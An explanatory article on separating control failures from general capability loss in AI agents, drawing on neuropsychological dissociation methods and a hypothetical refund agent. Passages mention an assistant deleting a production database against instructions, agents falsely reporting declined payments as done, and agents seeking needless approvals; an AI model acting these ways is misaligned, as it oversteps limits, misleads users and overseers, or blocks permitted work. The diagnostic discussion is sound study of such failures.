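# Telling a Specific Failure of Control from a General Loss of Capability in AI Agents

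## What separates an executive failure from a loss of capability

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks an ability the task needs, or because it has the ability but does not keep its behaviour directed at the goal. In the second case, it may drop a requirement, fall back on a habit or leave a plan half finished. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because a more able model makes up for a missing ability but may not help with a lapse of control. Neuropsychologists face a similar question about people with brain damage, and some of their methods can be tried on AI agents.

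Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent must check that each purchase is eligible and get a supervisor's approval before paying any refund above $200. For months it handles 90% of cases correctly, but then the rate falls to 60%. When an engineer asks what the rule is for a $350 refund, the agent still answers that a supervisor has to approve it.

The agent may be as able as ever and have stopped applying a rule it knows, but its correct answer to the engineer's question does not establish this. Several quite different faults would produce the same fall in performance.

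### Agent, harness, capability, reliability

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and returns an output. The harness is all the software around it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires a harness to have four things: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model observe and change things outside itself; management of the context window, the limited text the model can work from at any moment; and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions, such as a spending limit. (Engineers also use "harness" in a different sense, for the software that runs a benchmark and scores the results.) The refund agent's harness includes the instructions with the $200 rule, the order database, the payment tool and whatever record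 of the conversation reaches the model at each step.

The model and its harness are hard to separate. Developers now train leading models with particular harnesses, which is why *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) counts the harness as part of the agent's effective behaviour. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

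Capability is what a system can do under conditions that let it use its abilities fully, while performance is what it does on a given occasion. The refund figures, 90% and 60%, measure performance, and a fall in performance may or may not reflect a fall in capability. A general capability loss lowers ability across tasks that have little in common. It would also have made the refund agent worse at, say, summarising complaints and working out delivery dates.

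Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task, which an average success rate doesn't show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency of outcome by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the refund agent always gets the same 60 cases in 100 right and the other 40 wrong, its consistency is 1. If it instead gets every case right six times in ten, its consistency is 0.04. Both agents are 60% correct, but an engineer would look for different faults in them.

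### Executive functions and how they fail

Executive functions are the control processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal: holding the goal, inhibition, shifting, planning and monitoring. An executive failure occurs when this control fails while the abilities the task needs remain available. In an agent, each function fails in a recognisable way.

An agent fails to hold its goal when a constraint stops affecting what it does. The refund agent reads the $200 rule at the start, spends thirty messages discussing a broken dishwasher, and pays $350 without approval. If it can still state the rule correctly, this is goal neglect, a term from work on patients with frontal-lobe damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real incident that looks similar, in which an assistant made by the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, but the outcome alone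 does not show why the assistant did so.

Inhibition is the suppression of a habitual response when the situation calls for another. Most refunds are small and end with a call to the payment tool, so an agent that makes the same call too early on a large refund has failed to inhibit a habit. Set-shifting is the ability to abandon a routine once feedback shows that it no longer works. An agent that keeps calling a broken order-lookup tool when it could ask the customer for a receipt is showing perseveration, a failure of set-shifting. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 10.4% of failures to executing the same action more than three times.

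A planning failure can look like distraction. The agent checks eligibility and obtains approval, then answers the customer's question about an unrelated delivery and closes the case without paying the refund. In a monitoring failure, the payment tool returns "declined", but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls claims like this "execution hallucinations", where an agent reports completing a stage that it never carried out.

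"Executive" here describes a pattern of behaviour. It implies nothing yet about a separate module inside the model that does the controlling. Burnell and colleagues take the same position in their own list of cognitive abilities, which covers what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. (They file error monitoring under metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Where the border runs is partly a matter of convention.)

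### Getting worse, and never having been good

The word "loss" can mean that a system has got worse at something or that it never did it well. Comparing the system with its own past performance on the same cases shows whether it has got worse. To identify a weakness it always had, evaluators need to compare that ability with the system's other abilities or with other systems.

An executive failure is easy to mistake for a loss of capability. Suppose the refund agent has always handled small refunds correctly and always paid large ones without approval. While large refunds make up 10% of requests, it scores 90%. Then the retailer holds a sale of expensive appliances, large refunds rise to 40% of requests, and the score drops to 60%. The score dropped because the agent had failed to apply the approval rule from the start and large refunds became more common, not because it lost any capability.

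Language models plausibly have long-standing weaknesses of this sort. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey published tests in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and report that models have trouble with working memory, often stick to learned patterns when the context shifts, and adapt poorly to rapid changes of task. They trace these problems to the models' architecture and training, so a model would already have them when deployed. Many of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the weakness in a current model needs to be measured again.

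### Six rival explanations

Someone who wants to repair the refund agent has to choose among six explanations, each of which implies different further evidence.

| Explanation | What to expect of the refund agent | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | It errs even on a short, clean question that supplies the rule and every relevant fact; other tasks that need the same ability suffer too | A better model, or more training |
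| False belief about the situation | It applies the rule properly to wrong facts: it takes $350 for $35, or thinks that approval has already come | Clearer records and tool outputs |
| Failed control | It reports the rule and the amount correctly and pays anyway, more often in long or distracting conversations | A changed prompt, a reminder at the moment of payment, an automatic check |
| A different goal | Its errors lean one way and serve some other aim, such as closing cases fast, even when the case is short and simple | Retraining, or a clearer statement of what the retailer wants |
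| Fault in the harness or serving system | The fall begins with a software change, or hits some sessions and spares others; the same model does well by another route | A software fix |
| Chance | The rate recovers in a larger sample although nobody has changed anything | None |

Missing ability, false belief and failed control can all lead to the same wrong action. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found all three on one set of problems in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They built 1,200 test situations, half in a simulated household and half under a customer-service policy. Each had an ordered list of four rules, a record of events that established eight facts, and nine possible actions. They asked each model for the right action and, separately, for the facts. Most of the models score a supplied list of options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning.

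One of these, JEV, answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly and chose the right action every time when given only those facts, but it chose correctly only 79% of the time from the full record. Three other models chose correctly only 71% to 87% of the time even with the bare facts, so they had trouble applying the rules themselves. The reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly 93% of the time from the full record and every time from the bare facts. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its errors came mostly from false beliefs formed by misreading the record.

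JEV's pattern is the closest to an executive failure, though one can fairly object that combining facts scattered through a long record is a separate ability, and that JEV lacks it. Li and colleagues say that their results do not identify a model's internal computation. The same objection can be raised against any claim that an ability was "available", and the answer depends on how narrowly one defines the ability.

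The refund agent's correct recital of the approval rule is similarly ambiguous, because it is compatible with two different problems that researchers call a "knowing-doing gap." In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the phrase refers to a model that can write out the right algorithm for a problem but cannot execute it, which is a missing ability. In *MetaAct* (2026), it refers to an agent that does not follow a rule stated in its context when it selects an action.

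A repair can stop a failure without revealing its cause. In *MetaAct*, putting a rule in the prompt left violations largely unchanged, while turning the same rule into an executable check cut the violation rate to 1% on a simulated shopping site and to zero on a set of simulated science tasks. A retailer could similarly have the payment tool refuse any refund above $200 that lacks an approval code. But this check would stop the unapproved payment whatever caused it, so the retailer could not learn from its success whether the agent had misread the amount, neglected the rule or preferred to close the case quickly.

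A different goal is hard to recognise because scorers tend to record the resulting behaviour as error. Li and colleagues found an instance in airline and retail service tasks. When the expected next step was a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote back to the customer in 16.7% of cases and looked up the details again in another 5.3%. These responses made up 80% of its errors there, and Li and colleagues attribute them to a preference for caution. If the refund agent began to seek approval for $150 refunds, its score would fall in the same way, though some retailers would be content with the new behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note more generally that a wrong belief, an undesirable preference and a failure to act on available information can produce similar behaviour but need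 different interventions.

Software faults can look much like executive failure. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. One introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". An observer who saw only the behaviour might have diagnosed a failure to hold the goal, with some perseveration. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the fault lay in the harness rather than the models. Both descriptions are true in a sense. Control did fail in the agent as a whole, but the model was working from an incomplete record, so retraining it would have wasted money.

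The serving system, which runs the model and delivers its output, can also fail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for one model to servers set up for a different context length. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

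Before looking for a cause, the retailer should calculate how likely the drop is to have happened by chance. If the refund agent's true rate is still 90% and the retailer checks ten independent cases, six or fewer will be correct in about one of every eighty samples. A retailer who checks ten cases a day should expect four or five such days a year. With a hundred cases, a fall to 60% by chance is so unlikely that the retailer can disregard the possibility.

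## When a difference between two test scores shows a specific deficit

After ruling out chance, an engineer might give the refund agent two tests, one on recalling its instructions and one on following them over a long conversation. If recall stays good but following gets much worse, the agent may have kept its memory and lost its control, but the same pair of scores can also arise when nothing specific is wrong. Neuropsychologists have learnt this from studying patients, whose specific deficits they have inferred from such differences since the nineteenth century.

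### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is impaired performance on one task with spared, or much less impaired, performance on another. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) starts with an example the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes of the brain impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber saw that even if the ability to tell them apart by touch survives, this doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with sight more easily disturbed.

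The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave a simpler example in 1988, of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read. Shallice called this pattern a "resource artefact", in which a single system has lost some capacity and performance drops more on the harder task. The refund agent's scores may have the same explanation, since keeping to a rule through thirty messages about a dishwasher is probably harder than reciting it.

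Teuber proposed solving this problem by looking for another patient with the opposite pattern. In a double dissociation, one subject fails task A and passes task B, and another fails B and passes A. If B were merely harder than A, nobody should pass B and fail A.

Two patients with memory disorders show how much the opposite case can add. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Psychologists of the 1960s could explain this. In their model, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed plus something more, which HM had lost. The model also implied that anyone with a damaged short-term memory would have a damaged long-term memory. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury,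 could recall only the first of two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. When a colleague, Elizabeth Warrington, first described KF to Shallice, he told her that the combination was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to prefer models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

Recalling a rule and following it look like another such hierarchy. Following the rule seems to require everything that stating it requires, plus control. An agent that states the $200 rule and breaks it fits that picture. An agent that kept to the limit but could not state it would not fit, and would suggest that following a payment rule doesn't depend on whatever lets an agent state it, perhaps because training had instilled the habit.

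### What a crossed pattern rules out

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation even though they differ only in how much of a single resource, such as attention, they have lost. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, construct an example in which a mild case has 75% of the resource left and a severe case has 30%. On one task, scores fall in proportion to the resource, so the patients score 75 and 30. On a more resilient task, scores stay near perfect until about 30% of the resource has gone and then drop steeply. The mild case therefore does better on the resilient task, and the severe case does better on the proportional one.

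However, the mild case does better than the severe case on both tasks. Shallice's stricter requirement excludes such pairs because each patient must do better than the other on one of the two tasks.

Suppose that scores on both tasks depend on a single resource, and that having more of it never lowers either score. If A beats B on the first task, A must have more of the resource, so A must do at least as well as B on the second task. If B does better on the second task, the scores cannot both depend on a single resource in this way. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* formally proves the same result for measures of perception.

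The argument assumes that more of the resource never lowers a score, that both differences are larger than chance would produce, and that the resource affects the two patients' scores in the same way. The last assumption fails if, for example, one patient has adopted a new strategy since the injury. Cognitive neuropsychologists commonly assume that all healthy minds have the same basic organisation. Two versions of one agent may satisfy a similar assumption if they share a model and most of a harness, but that assumption is much less safe for two agents from different companies.

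Two tasks can share a great deal even when they don't depend on a single resource. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports results from 30 patients with damage to a bundle of nerve fibres that connects language areas. One patient named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words. Another named 28% of pictures and repeated every word. Despite this crossed pattern, the two scores were positively correlated across the whole group (0.73). An extra route for naming would explain the patient who named well, but not the correlation.

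Davies adds that both tasks might use the same two components in different proportions, so that damage to one component mainly hurts the first task and damage to the other mainly hurts the second, or that there might be no separate components at all. In Shallice's example, two patients have blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each sees where the other does not, but nobody would say that separate systems handle the two places. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that simulated networks without separate modules can also produce double dissociations.

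Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies thinks this is too strong and treats double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which shifts support from one theory to another. On that view, a crossed pattern in an agent is strong evidence against a uniform loss of ability, but it does not establish that the agent has a part responsible for control, or that this part has failed.

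### How a general deficit comes to look specific

The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman raised a different objection in 1973, based on their work on schizophrenia. People with schizophrenia tend to score below average on almost every kind of test, so researchers looked for the tests on which patients fell furthest behind. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Chapman and Chapman (1984) recall that contradictory findings puzzled them, and that they came to suspect many of these findings, including some of their own, reflected the patients' general deficit.

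Tests differ in discriminating power, which is how well they separate more able from less able people. A group that is worse at everything will fall furthest behind on the test that discriminates best, whatever that test measures. Other things being equal, tests discriminate best when their questions are of medium difficulty, because a question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong doesn't separate people at all.

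Two test scores can also differ because one test is more reliable than the other. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* defines reliability in psychological testing as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from measurement error. This is different from an agent's consistency over repeated runs. Suppose a patient is two standard deviations below average in each of two abilities. On a test with reliability R, the patient's expected score is 2√R standard deviations below average. If the test of the first ability has a reliability of 0.81 and the test of the second has a reliability of 0.36, the expected deficits are 1.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. A researcher who took these figures at face value would wrongly report a special weakness in the first ability.

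In their 1973 paper, Chapman and Chapman judged that artefacts clouded most of the several dozen studies of specific deficits published each year. They advised researchers to match the two tests on reliability, score distribution and question difficulty, using only healthy people's scores. Such matching is difficult. The Chapmans later proposed true score variance as a single measure of a test's discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) tested this measure in a simulation and found that it explained only about 10% of the variance in an ideal index.

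Suppose the refund agent's scores change as follows after an update. The percentages are invented to illustrate the problem.

| Test | Before | After | Points lost | Odds divided by | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling instructions | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| Following them over a long task | 80% | 60% | 20 | 2.67 | 2.0 |

The score on following has dropped more than three times as much as the score on recall in percentage points. The odds, or the number of successes per failure, have fallen from 24 to 9 on recall and from 4 to 1.5 on following. Both have fallen by a factor of 2.67, so the natural logarithm of the odds has dropped by 0.98 in each case. Measured by the growth in errors, recall has declined more, since its errors have multiplied by 2.5 while errors on following have doubled.

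None of these scales is correct for every purpose. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that researchers care about a probability of success only because it reflects something else, such as the strength of a memory, so they must specify how the probability maps onto it. Log-odds are a reasonable choice here because, in a simple and widely used model of testing, success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and a uniform loss of ability lowers the log-odds by the same amount on every question. On that scale, the scores give no evidence that the update specifically harmed instruction following.

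Statisticians call the pattern in the table an interaction, because the effect of the update depends on the test. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues call an interaction removable if stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order of the scores (a monotonic transformation) can make it disappear. Only interactions that cross over cannot be removed this way. Wagenmakers and colleagues suspect that experimental psychologists have largely forgotten this distinction. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) presents a statistical test for removable interactions.

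A crossed pattern would appear if the retailer tried two alternative updates and got these results. After update A, the agent recalls 95% of its instructions and follows 60% of them. After update B, it recalls 80% and follows 75%. Recall is better after A and following is better after B. This stays true if the retailer converts the scores to log-odds, error counts or any other scale that preserves their order from better to worse, even if each test uses a different scale. If the differences are real, the updates cannot have removed different amounts of one general ability.

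### One patient against a small control group

In neuropsychology, it is hard to tell whether a difference is real because researchers often have only one patient with a rare injury and a handful of healthy controls. Researchers used to calculate how many standard deviations the patient scored below the controls' average and look up the result in the normal distribution. With few controls, this method exaggerates how abnormal the patient is, because it treats rough estimates of the healthy population's mean and standard deviation as exact.

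John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite developed most of the methods now in use for such cases, which Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out in full. The simplest, which Crawford and David Howell popularised in 1998, compares the patient's score x with the mean m and standard deviation s of n controls:

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

The researcher looks up t in the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The resulting probability also estimates the share of healthy people who would score lower than the patient. With five controls and a patient who scores two standard deviations below the controls' average, the older method gives a share of 2.3%, and this formula gives 7.1%.

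Rittmo and McIntosh apply the formula to DF, a patient whose brain damage left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. When two objects weigh the same, most people feel that the smaller one is heavier. DF experienced this illusion less strongly than the average of 28 controls when she had visual cues to size (t = −1.72). An estimated 4.8% of healthy people would show an even weaker illusion, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%.

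A dissociation requires a test of the difference between two scores. Crawford and Garthwaite's version, the revised standardised difference test of 2005, first expresses each of the patient's scores as a number of standard deviations from the controls' mean, z₁ and z₂. It then calculates

ψ = (z₁ − z₂) / √{ ((n + 1)/n) × [ 2 − 2r + 2(1 − r²)/(n − 1) + (1 − r²)(5 + c² + r(1 + c²)) / (2(n − 1)²) ] }

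where r is the correlation between the two tests among the controls, and c is the value that t must exceed for significance. The difference is significant if ψ, ignoring its sign, is greater than c. Most of the work is done by 2 − 2r, and the longer terms correct for the small number of controls.

Suppose there are ten controls, and a patient scores 0.5 standard deviations below the controls' average on one test and 3 below on the other. At the usual 5% level, c is 2.26. If the tests correlate at 0.6, ψ is 2.39, which exceeds c, so the patient shows a dissociation. If they correlate at only 0.2, ψ is 1.74 and the same gap doesn't count as a dissociation, because healthy people often do well on one such test and badly on the other. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two large samples of patients and pairs of tests whose correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. When they ignored the correlations,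 they could miss many dissociations, especially between closely related tests.

A common shortcut is to count a patient as dissociated if one score falls below a cut-off for normality and the other does not. Two nearly equal scores can meet this criterion. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) found that such criteria very often reported a dissociation in simulated patients who had equal deficits on both tasks. Crawford and Garthwaite's test can also give false alarms when patients do extremely badly on both tasks. In one simulation, its false alarm rate reached 35% when both scores were eight standard deviations from the controls' mean.

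Adding more controls has limited benefit. It gives a better estimate of how much healthy people vary, but it does not reduce that variation, and a patient's result has to stand out from it. Rittmo and McIntosh therefore recommend testing each ability with several tasks, on more than one occasion.

### What changes when the patient is an agent

An engineer can run an agent hundreds of times, and can often run the version from before the update as well. The older version then replaces the healthy controls, and the engineer tests whether the agent has changed rather than whether it is unusual. Control-group methods are still useful for comparing an agent with a few other models, but models that share a base or much of their training data are not independent controls.

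Each run of the refund agent usually ends in a success or a failure, so the natural analysis uses log-odds rather than averages. The engineer estimates the interaction between test and version, which is how much more the log-odds fell on following than on recall. In the invented example the estimate is zero, but if each of the four percentages comes from 200 independent runs, the 95% interval is about −0.96 to +0.96. The factor by which the odds of success fell on following might therefore be anywhere from 2.6 times smaller to 2.6 times larger than the factor on recall. The engineer has not found a specific deficit, but has not ruled one out. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the 96% score, which depends on only eight failures.

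Runs are also rarely independent, because many of them repeat the same task. Suppose the 200 runs on a test consist of ten refund cases with 20 runs each, and differences between the cases account for half of the variance in outcomes. Those 200 runs estimate the agent's success rate on refund cases in general about as precisely as 19 independent runs would. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same ten cases would be no more precise than 20 independent runs, because ten cases are a small sample of the refunds that customers might ask for.

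Giving both versions the same cases helps, because each case then acts as its own control. But an update may hurt some cases much more than others, and only additional cases can average that out. One suitable model is

log-odds of success on case i = aᵢ + (b + wᵢ) × after + d × after × following

Here "after" is 1 for the updated version and 0 for the old one, and "following" is 1 for cases from the following test and 0 for cases from the recall test. The term aᵢ is the starting log-odds for case i, b is the average change on recall, and wᵢ is how much case i's change differs from the average. The extra change on following is d, which would be negative if there were a specific deficit in following. If all the cases on a test were equally hard and changed equally, the invented figures would give b = −0.98 and d = 0.

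Resampling can give a similar answer without a formal model. A program draws cases at random with replacement from each test, then draws runs at random within each chosen case, and recalculates the interaction. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that reflects uncertainty about both cases and runs. Resampling only the runs would make the interval too narrow.

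### Reversed association and state-trace analysis

The argument from a crossed pattern relied on the assumption that more of the resource never lowers a score, which can easily fail for agents. Suppose an update makes the refund agent more cautious. It now gets approval for more of its large refunds, but it also seeks needless approval for more of its small ones. Its score on large refunds rises and its score on small refunds falls, producing a crossed pattern even though only the agent's caution has changed.

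In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association, which requires at least three conditions. The two scores must move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij say this pattern is enough to infer that at least two processes underlie the behaviour.

In the refund agent it might look like this (the figures are again invented):

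| Condition | Recalls instructions | Follows them |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 95% | 85% |
| Long conversation | 85% | 60% |
| Long conversation, with the harness replacing old messages by a summary | 80% | 75% |

Lengthening the conversation lowers both scores. Adding the summary lowers recall further, perhaps because the summary drops some of the wording, but improves following, perhaps because it removes distractions. A single quantity could not produce all three rows, whether it helped on both tests or helped on one and hurt on the other.

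State-trace analysis generalises this idea. The researcher plots one score against the other, with a point for each condition, and checks whether a curve that only rises or only falls could pass through all the points. The points must lie on such a curve if a single hidden quantity drives both scores and each score only rises or only falls as that quantity grows. The method does not assume that any particular scale, such as percentages, odds or errors, is the right one. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations depended on assuming a straight-line relation between the hidden quantity and the score, and disappeared under state-trace analysis.

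The method needs at least two measures and two things to vary. *Interactions of working and long-term memory* plotted people's accuracy on sets of up to three items, which working memory can hold, against their accuracy on larger sets. The conditions differed in the interference from earlier material and in whether people did another task before recall. Such experiments are laborious with human volunteers, but an engineer can test an agent under dozens of conditions overnight. Random error will push some points off the line, so the engineer has to show that the departure is larger than the sampling of cases and runs would produce.

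A single rising line is weaker evidence for one hidden quantity than a departure from the line is for several. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, an analysis of how Chinese participants recognise faces of their own and other races, explains that several hidden quantities can produce a single line if they affect the two scores in related ways. Changing a different feature of the experiment may then reveal them. A departure from the line also does not identify the processes involved. In the example above, the second process could be control or the ability to find information in a long text.

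### Designing tests that can separate control from ability

Comparing two versions of the same refund conversation would be better than comparing recall of the rule with following it. Both versions have the same messages and length, but the approval rule appears at the start of one and just before the payment in the other. The agent needs the same arithmetic, tools and understanding of the rule in both, but must hold the rule for longer when it appears early. An update that made the agent worse at reading amounts should lower its scores on both versions, while one that made it worse at holding a goal should lower its score more on the version with the early rule.

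The older agent may get almost every case right when the rule comes late, and a score near 100% leaves little room to see a difference in ability. The engineer could make the cases harder by having the agent add up several items to find the total. Both versions of the test need this change, because changing only the easier one would introduce another difference between them. The early-rule version will probably still be somewhat harder, and matching the two exactly would make the comparison less clean. A reasonable compromise is to keep the older agent's scores well away from both 0% and 100%, and to match the difficulty as closely as the design allows. Following the Chapmans' advice about healthy subjects, the engineer should match the versions using only the older agent's scores, before looking at the newer agent's.

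Varying the demand in steps also helps, for instance by placing the rule 5, 15, 30 or 60 messages before the payment. *Windows to the soul* describes a similar method in vision research on schizophrenia, where researchers measure how performance changes with a property of the stimulus to help distinguish a specific deficit from a general one. For the refund agent, a general loss should already be visible at five messages, while a failure to hold the rule should grow with the distance.

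Any single test of holding a goal also tests other things, so the engineer needs several. Besides following the approval rule, the agent might have to reply in the customer's language and record a reason for each refund. If it follows all three requirements less reliably as the conversation grows, a problem with holding goals becomes more plausible. If it becomes less reliable only on the approval rule, the engineer should first look for a cause specific to that rule, such as a change in the description of the payment tool.

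## Controlling for general ability in patients and in models

Matched tests take a lot of work to build, and clinicians often have only standard tests that differ in many ways. They can instead measure a patient's general ability separately and check whether the patient does worse on a test of control than healthy people of the same general ability. If the patient does not, a poor score on the test of control is no reason to suspect anything beyond a general loss of ability. Researchers have applied this method to several brain disorders, and the results cast doubt on some of the best-known tests of executive function.

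### The regression and its residual

To compare a group of patients with healthy controls, researchers usually use analysis of covariance, a regression of the form

control scoreᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × abilityᵢ + b₂ × patientᵢ + eᵢ

The variable "patient" is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people. The slope b₁ is the expected rise in the control score for each additional point of general ability, and the usual version assumes the same slope in both groups. The coefficient b₂ is the expected difference in control score between a patient and a healthy person with the same ability score. It equals the difference between the groups' average control scores minus b₁ times the difference between their average ability scores. The residual eᵢ is the difference between person i's control score and the score the regression predicts.

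For a single patient, a researcher can fit the regression to healthy people only and measure how far the patient's score is from the prediction. Suppose general ability and card sorting correlate at 0.6 among healthy people, and a patient scores 1.5 standard deviations below average on ability and 2.4 below on card sorting. The regression predicts a card-sorting score 0.9 below average, so the residual is −1.5. Among healthy people of the same ability, scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the patient is about 1.9 standard deviations below the prediction. About 3% of healthy people of that ability would score lower.

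Besides control, the residual contains everything else that affects card sorting but not the ability test, including eyesight, motivation and luck. If the ability test is imprecise, the residual also contains some general ability. Suppose the patients have lost only general ability, and the ability test has a reliability of 0.7. Measurement error then flattens the slope to 70% of its true value, so the regression removes only 70% of the gap in card sorting scores. The other 30% looks like a specific deficit, which is another form of the Chapmans' problem of unequal tests.

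### Intelligent patients with disorganised behaviour

Some patients with frontal-lobe damage do well on intelligence tests but cannot organise an ordinary day. In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with traumatic injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, perception and language, and two also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage.

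Shallice and Burgess gave patients two tasks made of easy parts. In the Six Elements Test, the patient has 15 minutes for three kinds of activity, such as arithmetic and naming pictures, with two sets of each. Nobody can finish all six sets in that time, so the patient has to leave sets unfinished to do some of each. In the Multiple Errands Test, the patient goes to a shopping street with a list of small purchases to make and facts to find out, and must follow a few rules, such as entering a shop only to buy something.

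All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess could rule out forgotten instructions and lack of motivation, and concluded that the patients failed to reactivate an intention after a delay when nothing around them signalled it. The refund agent fails in much the same way when it closes a case without paying an approved refund. Three patients are enough to show that this failure can occur in highly intelligent people, but too few to show how often it does.

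John Duncan, a British neuroscientist, questioned whether the patients' intelligence was intact. Conventional intelligence tests rely considerably on learned knowledge, such as vocabulary, which frontal damage tends to spare. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, needs different tests, such as finding the missing piece of a pattern. In 1995, Duncan and colleagues found that scores on the two kinds of test differed substantially in three patients with frontal damage, but not in five with damage elsewhere. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues caution in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022) that it is hard to generalise from so few patients.

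Duncan and colleagues followed this in 1996 with a study of goal neglect. Pairs of letters and digits appeared on a screen, and people read out the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign showed which side to read next. Some people ignored the sign even though they could explain what it meant. Patients with frontal lobe damage did this often, but so did some healthy people, mainly those with low fluid intelligence.

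This finding makes it harder to separate executive failure from general ability. Goal neglect was most common in people with low general ability, even though it seems to be a clear case of failed control in someone who has the necessary abilities. Duncan explains this by arguing that fluid intelligence tests themselves depend on control, because a person has to break a new problem into steps and take them in order. He attributes this process to a "multiple-demand" network of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of task.

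### How much fluid intelligence explains

If Duncan is right, a measure of fluid intelligence should account for many of the deficits that clinicians call executive. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) tested this using, among other measures, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to work out the current rule and to find the new one when it changes. Patients with frontal lobe lesions did worse than healthy people, but fluid intelligence entirely explained the difference.

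General ability did not fully explain the patients' deficits in interpreting proverbs, recognising social blunders or performing the Hotel Task. In the Hotel Task, which resembles the Six Elements Test, a person has 15 minutes to try five office jobs, such as compiling bills and sorting coins, and must also remember to open and close the garage doors at set times. The ideal is to spend three minutes on each job, and the score is the total deviation from this in seconds.

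*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) reports enough figures for readers to follow the adjustment step by step. The study tested 15 patients and 14 controls, and measured general ability by combining tests of memory, drawing and simple number tracing. The patients scored about 1.6 standard deviations below the controls on this measure. The last column of the table is calculated from the published means, standard deviations and correlations. A positive gap means the patients did worse.

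| Test | Gap before adjustment | Correlation with general ability within groups | Gap after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | 1.8 rules completed | 0.44 | 0.7 (−0.6 to 2.1) |
| Verbal fluency (words beginning with P in a minute) | 5.7 words | 0.51 | 1.3 (−3.3 to 6.0) |
| Trail making (joining numbers and letters alternately) | 70 seconds | 0.68 | −13 (−70 to 43) |
| Hotel Task | 230 seconds | 0.05 | 215 (24 to 405) |

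After adjustment, the deficits in card sorting, fluency and trail making were no longer significant, but the deficit on the Hotel Task remained significant (p = 0.03). A deficit also remained on a gambling task that tests decision-making. The nonsignificant results don't rule out a deficit, however. More than a third of the card-sorting gap remains, and the interval includes a deficit as large as the original one. The remaining gaps are about 0.5 standard deviations for card sorting and 1.1 for the Hotel Task, and their intervals overlap heavily. This study alone therefore doesn't establish that the deficits on these two tests differ after adjustment.

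The Hotel Task deficit remained after adjusting for general ability mainly because the task's correlation with general ability was only 0.05, so the adjustment subtracted almost nothing. Multitasking may depend on something other than general ability, but a noisy test would also produce a low correlation. With 29 participants, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.33 to 0.42.

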